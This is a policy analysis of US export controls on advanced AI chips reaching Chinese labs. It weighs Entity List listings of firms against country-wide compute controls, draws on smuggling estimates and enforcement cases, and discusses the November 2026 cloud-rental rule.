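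Megaspeed is the best case for using the Entity List against the supply of chips to Chinese labs. Nvidia's internal ban evidently did not keep its newest products away from the company. If BIS had listed Megaspeed in mid-2025, any supplier of US-controlled chips would have needed a licence to sell to it, with criminal penalties for selling without one. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained in November 2026 that the Commerce Department had been late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. But listing Megaspeed's customers would not have had the same effect, because Megaspeed was the company importing the chips.

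The allegation about Moonshot in Thailand is harder to assess. In July 2026, the White House official Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distillation and also wrote that the company had "acquired GB300-equipped servers" and "accessed GB300s in Thailand", probably to train its models. He said this broke US export rules. Neither Moonshot nor Nvidia responded to requests for comment, according to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026).

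Kratsios combined two activities that differed in legal status. Moonshot needed a licence to buy GB300 servers, whether in Thailand or in China, but renting time on somebody else's GB300s was generally lawful in July, four months before the new rule. Kratsios did not publish evidence showing how Moonshot got the chips.

That month, an administration official told The Information that discussions about listing Moonshot were preliminary. BIS does not appear to have announced any findings from its investigation of Moonshot's chips by early December.

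### Smuggling

The best-known estimate of smuggling comes from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a 2025 CNAS working paper by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist. It puts the number of AI chips smuggled into China in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median estimate of about 140,000.

Grunewald and Fist could not count the chips directly, so they combined press reports and online sales listings in a probabilistic model, which turns uncertain inputs into a range of possible totals. Where sellers gave stock figures, listings for servers averaged about 1,200 chips and listings for separate cards about 400. Together, the listings implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. Grunewald and Fist call these data patchy and probably unreliable, so the width of the range matters as much as the median. Sellers can exaggerate their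 stock, two sellers may advertise the same chips, and some smugglers never advertise.

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, has since compiled allegations of diverted or missing chips. By the end of 2025, the chips in these allegations had the combined computing power of almost 300,000 H100s, a quarter of what Epoch AI estimates China had legally imported or made itself. If every allegation were true and all the chips had reached China, they would have made up about a fifth of the total from all three sources. Epoch AI warns that the true amount could be higher or lower, because courts have not tested most of the allegations and some smuggling goes unnoticed. Part of its work also draws on the CNAS estimate, so the two figures do not independently confirm each other.

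Court cases offer firmer evidence of smaller amounts. In October 2025, a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner pleaded guilty in a case involving at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s that they and others had illegally exported or tried to export. At typical prices, that is several thousand chips. Convictions cover only schemes that investigators catch, so they give a minimum for the amount of smuggling.

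Gregory Allen, an AI policy specialist at CSIS, testified to the House science committee that he had found no public evidence of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips before October 2023, when Chinese companies could still legally buy the H800. Industry sources told him that large operations were smuggling H100s by early 2024. That year, journalists at The Information interviewed participants in eight smuggling networks.

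DeepSeek said it had trained its models on H800s, which it could have bought legally until October 2023. Allen points out that DeepSeek would have had good reason to hide any use of H100s, because disclosing it would have meant admitting to something illegal under US law, but that motive is not evidence that DeepSeek lied.

US officials have made stronger claims than Allen. The State Department official who accused DeepSeek in 2025 of using shell companies in Southeast Asia also said it had large numbers of H100s. Nvidia replied that, according to its own review, DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. In February 2026 another senior official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its newest model on Blackwell chips, which no company could legally sell to DeepSeek in China. The official did not say how the government knew. Officials may have intelligence they cannot publish, but without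 it outsiders cannot tell how many chips DeepSeek has or how it got them.

Some newer evidence comes from business documents. Bloomberg reported in November 2026 that Moonshot had signed a deal to rent 32 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips inside China, where their sale is banned. Such servers normally hold eight chips each, so the deal would cover about 256. Moonshot disputes the documents (Stan's *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (2026)). Chinese financing records also describe a rack of GB300s as security for a $14 million loan in Shanghai. The Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte says it shipped racks to Malaysia under an export licence (EconoTimes' *Gigabyte Says Blackwell Racks Were Shipped to Malaysia Under an Export License* (2026)).

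Listing a lab does little more to stop smuggling, because the trade is already illegal. A listed name on the paperwork would help prosecutors, but smugglers rarely put the final customer's name there. In the deal that Bloomberg described, Moonshot would have rented the chips from a company in China, beyond the practical reach of American prosecutors.

### Do the leaks mean the controls have failed?

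Defenders of export controls reply that a control can work without stopping every chip. Smugglers charge for the risk, and their customers may not get the manufacturer's support. Smuggled chips also tend to arrive in small batches. This seriously hampers training a large model, which needs thousands of chips working closely together, but matters less for running a finished model.

The documented cases support the point about numbers better than the point about cost. Even CNAS's median of 140,000 smuggled chips is far below the nearly one million H200s that, by one estimate, Chinese companies could have bought under the January 2026 policy. Tencent's rental deal works out at $80,000 per chip, compared with about $45,000 for each GB300 that Megaspeed imported. However, the difference does not measure what the controls cost Tencent, because the rental price presumably includes buildings, electricity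 and staff, much of which Tencent would have had to pay for at home anyway.

Even a modest number of chips nationally can matter a great deal to one lab. If Kratsios is right, Moonshot used GB300s to train Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models on industry benchmarks. That would be a serious failure if the controls are meant to keep Chinese labs from building such models, but the controls may still be working if they are meant to limit how many models the labs can train and how widely they can offer them. Moonshot's search for chips in Europe, Indonesia and China suggests it had fewer than it wanted.

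## Whether to control computing power or named firms

Moonshot had trouble getting chips even though it was not on the Entity List. The rules that kept it from buying the best ones restricted those chips for all Chinese companies. Several analysts have argued for strengthening such controls, though mostly without discussing whether to list labs.

### The argument for compute

Lennart Heim, who led RAND's research on compute, set out his case in February 2025, soon after DeepSeek reported training a model comparable to GPT-4 for $5.6 million. Some commentators took the low cost as proof that chip controls had backfired, but Heim and Ashley Lin replied in RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) that AI had been getting cheaper for years. Over the previous twelve years, better algorithms had halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, a 262,000-fold reduction,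 and chip performance for the same price had doubled every two years. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

A lab with few chips can use efficiency gains to reproduce existing models cheaply, while one with hundreds of thousands can use them to build something better and has room for many more failed experiments. Newer models also give better answers with more computing time per question, so compute matters after training too. Heim and Lin therefore thought that efficiency made it more important to keep the American lead in chips.

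Heim and Lin recommended restricting the H20, updating the rules faster and giving BIS more money and technical staff. Neither their commentary nor Heim's January 2025 interview about the AI Diffusion Framework discusses listing labs. Their argument does point to a weakness in listing, though they do not draw that conclusion themselves. If efficient methods spread quickly, another Chinese lab with enough chips can replace a listed one, and a lab can become prominent quickly, as DeepSeek did in less than two years.

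Compute controls also weaken as algorithms become more efficient. If algorithms keep improving at the rate Heim and Lin describe, a cluster just under the November 2026 limit on cloud rental will, in two years, be able to do work that today requires eight times its computing power. Heim acknowledged in the interview that technology eventually passes any fixed limit, and that officials would have to keep reviewing where to set it.

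### The AI Diffusion Framework

The AI Diffusion Framework, which the Biden administration issued as the AI Diffusion Rule, sorted countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 allies could buy chips freely, while China and other countries under US arms embargoes could still get none. Most of the world fell in between. Heim explained the options for buyers there in ChinaTalk's *AI Diffusion Export Controls*, a podcast discussion:

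- Orders below the equivalent of about 1,700 H100s needed little more than a notice to BIS.
- Larger orders needed a licence and counted toward a limit of roughly 50,000 H100s for each country.
- Companies that wanted to build on a bigger scale could apply to become "verified end users", which meant accounting for their chips twice a year, admitting BIS inspectors and meeting security standards.

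A large American cloud company with verified status would have had to keep at least half of its AI compute in the United States and at least three quarters in top-tier countries. It could have put no more than 7 percent in any one middle-tier country. A company with a million chips could have placed up to 70,000 in Malaysia, for example.

The framework would have changed little inside China, but it would have hurt labs there by limiting the supply of chips they could rent elsewhere. Dylan Patel, a chip industry analyst, said in the same discussion that Malaysia was adding about three gigawatts of data centres in a few years, roughly Meta's worldwide capacity at the start of 2024. He said much of it was for ByteDance and other Chinese companies.

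Heim wanted regulators to look beyond chips, which people can smuggle, and ask "Who's using the computing power?" A verified company would have had a continuing relationship with BIS and would have had to check what its customers did with the compute. Jimmy Goodrich, a consultant to RAND, gave an example of why a single check was not enough. He had seen reports that Nvidia inspected data centres to confirm that its chips were there, and that the operators then packed up and shipped out everything. He left open whether the Commerce Department could run a system as large as the framework.

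The Trump administration did not enforce the framework, and the Bureau of Industry and Security formally rescinded it in November 2026, in the same rule that restricted cloud rental. The new rule extends chip licence requirements to five more countries, whereas the framework covered most of the world, but it is stricter about Chinese customers. Its rental threshold equals about 760 H100s. Under the framework, a buyer in a middle-tier country could have ordered more than twice that number without the order counting towards the national limit.

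### Leaks in the chipmaking controls

The best-documented leaks in export controls on particular buyers come from chipmaking. Gregory Allen describes two in CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, relying largely on unnamed officials and industry sources.

SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, needed American machines for etching, coating and inspecting silicon wafers. The United States barred some machines from all of China but restricted others only for certain buyers and uses. Two smaller Chinese chipmakers, SiEn and Pensun, could legally buy the second type. They told American suppliers they would make only older kinds of chips and had no ties to Huawei. According to Allen's sources, the two firms bought more machines than their customers' orders justified because they expected tighter controls. They negotiated a sale to SMIC in late 2024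 and completed it in early 2025. Moving the machines legally would have required a new licence, but SMIC was already using American equipment illegally.

The other case involves Huawei. In 2020 the Commerce Department tightened the company's Entity List restrictions, which seemed to cut it off from TSMC's advanced factories. But officials told CSIS that TSMC made more than 2 million dies, the pieces of silicon that carry a chip's circuits, for Huawei's AI chips. Huawei had ordered the dies through shell companies. Each of its Ascend 910C chips uses two dies, and about three quarters of the chips survive final assembly, so these dies could yield some 750,000 working chips.

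Huawei's success is weaker evidence against lists than it seems, because the shell companies also got round country-wide controls. By October 2023, those controls were supposed to keep every Chinese designer of advanced AI chips out of TSMC's factories. Washington responded in January 2025 with the Foundry Rule, which makes manufacturers presume that certain advanced chips are restricted unless, for example, the designer is on an approved list. The rule therefore also relies on naming firms, but it names trusted ones. Allen expected it to stop most shell companies, though he warned that an approved designer might be tempted to order chips for Huawei.

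Country-wide controls also have weaknesses, and one is that companies can stockpile if they learn of a ban early. News of a planned ban on selling China high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need to move data quickly, leaked in the summer of 2024. Huawei used the months before the ban took effect in December to stockpile at least a year's supply, according to Allen's industry sources. BIS can add a company to the Entity List without such warning, although DeepSeek has now known for months that it might be listed.

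Chris McGuire reached a similar view of buyer-based controls from a study of chipmaking equipment. In *Protecting the Foundation*, his testimony to a House subcommittee, he said that "entity-based measures alone cannot keep pace" with China's construction of chip factories and its complex corporate structures (McGuire, 2025). He considered country-wide controls easier to run and much harder to evade inside China. He noted that some unlisted factories tied to Huawei are across the street from listed ones. Another company, GTX Semiconductor, existed specifically to get around the restrictions on its listed parent.

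But McGuire also asked the Commerce Department to add every parent company and subsidiary of China's main chipmakers to the list, and he said earlier listings had done serious damage. Fujian Jinhua, a memory-chip maker that the first Trump administration listed in 2018, nearly went out of business.

### How far the chipmaking cases apply to labs

Fujian Jinhua needed American machines in its own factory and had no good substitute for them. An AI lab can rent its most important equipment from someone else, so a listing is unlikely to hurt it as badly as it hurt Jinhua.

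The SiEn and Pensun case applies to some chips better than others. Those two companies could legally buy the machines. No company in China can freely buy a Blackwell chip, so a lab cannot use an unlisted Chinese company as a legal front for one. In early 2025, however, Zhipu needed a licence to buy the H20 and most other Chinese companies did not. One of those companies could have bought H20s and rented them to Zhipu without moving them, whereas SMIC had to transport heavy machines and install them in its plant.

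Like Huawei at TSMC, a lab that cannot buy or rent computing power in its own name can hide behind a shell company. This can defeat both named-firm and country-wide controls. Once an investigator finds the shell, a named-firm control requires BIS to add it to the Entity List or prove that it was acting for a listed company. Under a rule based on headquarters, BIS only has to prove that the shell has a Chinese parent, whichever lab was behind it.

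### A list that keeps moving

Supporters of the Entity List say that BIS should keep adding new shell companies as they appear. BIS made additions every 35 days on average from 2018 to 2024, according to Koren and Spicher. At that pace it would have published about seven rounds between late October 2025 and late June 2026, but it published none. Koren and Spicher argue that a list that stops growing covers fewer and fewer of the companies that matter, because buyers keep moving to new intermediaries.

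BIS listed Tenco Technology in 2019 for trying to obtain American electronics for Iranian weapons. The company changed its name in 2022 and again in 2024, to names with no obvious connection to the old one, and BIS had to amend its entry. A supplier checking orders against an out-of-date list would not have found the new name on it.

Philip Luck compares the list to whack-a-mole. A listed company needs only to register a new name, while BIS has to spend staff time on each renamed company. According to Allen, in early 2025 BIS had fewer than 600 employees and a budget of just under $200 million for all US export controls.

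This argument supports listing intermediaries more than listing famous labs. An entry for an obscure company gives sellers new information, as one of Reuters' sources pointed out, but most people in the chip trade already know who DeepSeek is.

The backlog that Reuters uncovered in June 2026 included DeepSeek. If some of the other companies waiting to be listed were little-known suppliers or buyers, delaying their entries may have done more harm than delaying DeepSeek's. Listing a famous lab also gives it a stronger reason to buy through little-known companies, so BIS would have to list many of those companies too to keep the lab's listing effective.

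### The affiliates rule

BIS tried to reduce this work in September 2025. Its affiliates rule extended Entity List restrictions to any company at least 50 percent owned by one or more listed companies, so BIS did not have to name each one. Koren and Spicher cite an estimate that the rule covered 20,000 more companies in China alone.

The rule would have automatically covered subsidiaries like Inspur's, which BIS had to list separately. If Zhipu set up a wholly owned company in Singapore, the restrictions would have applied from its first day. But an unrelated reseller could have escaped them, as could a company in which Zhipu held 49 percent, even if Zhipu controlled it by other means. The rule also would not have extended Apex's listing to its parent, Alibaba, because it covered a listed company's subsidiaries but not its owners.

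China answered with sweeping export restrictions on rare earths, which Tan attributes partly to the affiliates rule and partly to heavy US tariffs. The restrictions could have done serious harm, because China makes 93 percent of the world's magnets, which the American defence industry needs. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Busan that autumn, both sides de-escalated, and BIS suspended the affiliates rule for a year.

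The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extends it to 10 January 2027. China also extended its suspension of export controls on 16 American organisations by two months. Its commerce ministry said this carried out what the two governments had agreed in their latest trade talks, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026).

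The affiliates rule, the most systematic fix to the Entity List, therefore depends on trade negotiations, and suppliers cannot be sure whether it will apply in mid-January. It matters less for advanced chips than it did in 2025, because the chip controls and the new rental rule already cover any company whose ultimate parent is in China. The affiliates rule would mainly add restrictions on other American goods.

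### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has considered controlling rented compute more directly. The Remote Access Security Act would redefine "exports" to include remote access, so BIS could regulate rentals wherever the chips were and fine or prosecute companies that broke the rules. Once BIS issued regulations, cloud providers would have to verify that their customers either faced no restrictions or had a licence.

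The House passed a first version in 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. By May 2026 the House had passed a revised one with support from both parties. Its sponsor, Mike Lawler, called cloud rentals the "weakest link" in US export controls.

Tan makes the main argument for the bill, which is that stopping a Chinese company from buying a chip makes little sense if it can rent the same chip over the internet. Blocking rentals would also make Washington's power to grant or refuse chip licences more valuable in negotiations, since Chinese companies would have fewer alternatives.

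Tan also gives several reasons for caution:

- Washington can use the threat of cutting off rentals only once, and doing so early might speed up China's own chipmaking for little immediate gain.
- China could retaliate, as it did over the affiliates rule.
- The cost of checking customers could push foreign data centres toward Chinese chips, although China has few to spare for export.
- American intelligence agencies may learn something about Chinese labs from their use of American cloud services.

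The November 2026 rule has made part of this debate outdated. BIS restricted large rentals from overseas data centres without waiting for Congress, so some of the risks Tan describes have already begun. The bill would still add authority over data centres inside the United States, where BIS now has little. Tan thinks it makes sense to cover both together, because otherwise a Chinese lab that loses access to chips in Malaysia can look for them in Virginia.

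The bill could also strengthen Zhipu's listing. If the law treated renting chips as an export, BIS could require a licence for Zhipu to rent even a few, while letting unlisted labs rent chips without one below some threshold.

Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar proposed a weaker measure, the Cloud Security Act, in June 2026. It would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026). This might produce useful leads, but a provider that profits from a suspicious customer would have little reason to report it.

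### Compute controls still need names

A data centre operator needs to know more than the number of chips to apply the November 2026 rule. Suppose a new company in Singapore wants to rent 400 B200s, which is above the threshold. The operator needs a US licence if the company's ultimate parent is in Beijing, but not if the company is genuinely Singaporean. Operators must therefore investigate who owns or controls their customers, directly or indirectly. They must also know something about what the chips will be used for, because the rule exempts recommendation systems.

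Shell companies can get around these checks, as they do the Entity List, and Tan notes that private networks can also disguise a user's location. The rule adds up compute across linked sites, which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources and balance workloads. So a lab that rents from two unconnected companies might stay under the limit at each.

A headquarters test has an advantage over a list of labs because it covers new Chinese companies before officials in Washington identify them. But it may miss a company that moves its headquarters and ownership out of China, or a foreign intermediary that buys on a Chinese lab's behalf. BIS can add either one to the Entity List. Even under the November rule, foreigners who help others evade it risk being added to the list.

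Tan would combine the two approaches. Providers would apply strict identity checks to companies on the Entity List and their affiliates, and would audit any other customer whose use of compute passed a certain level. This would let them screen known risks at any scale and still catch large users not yet on the list.
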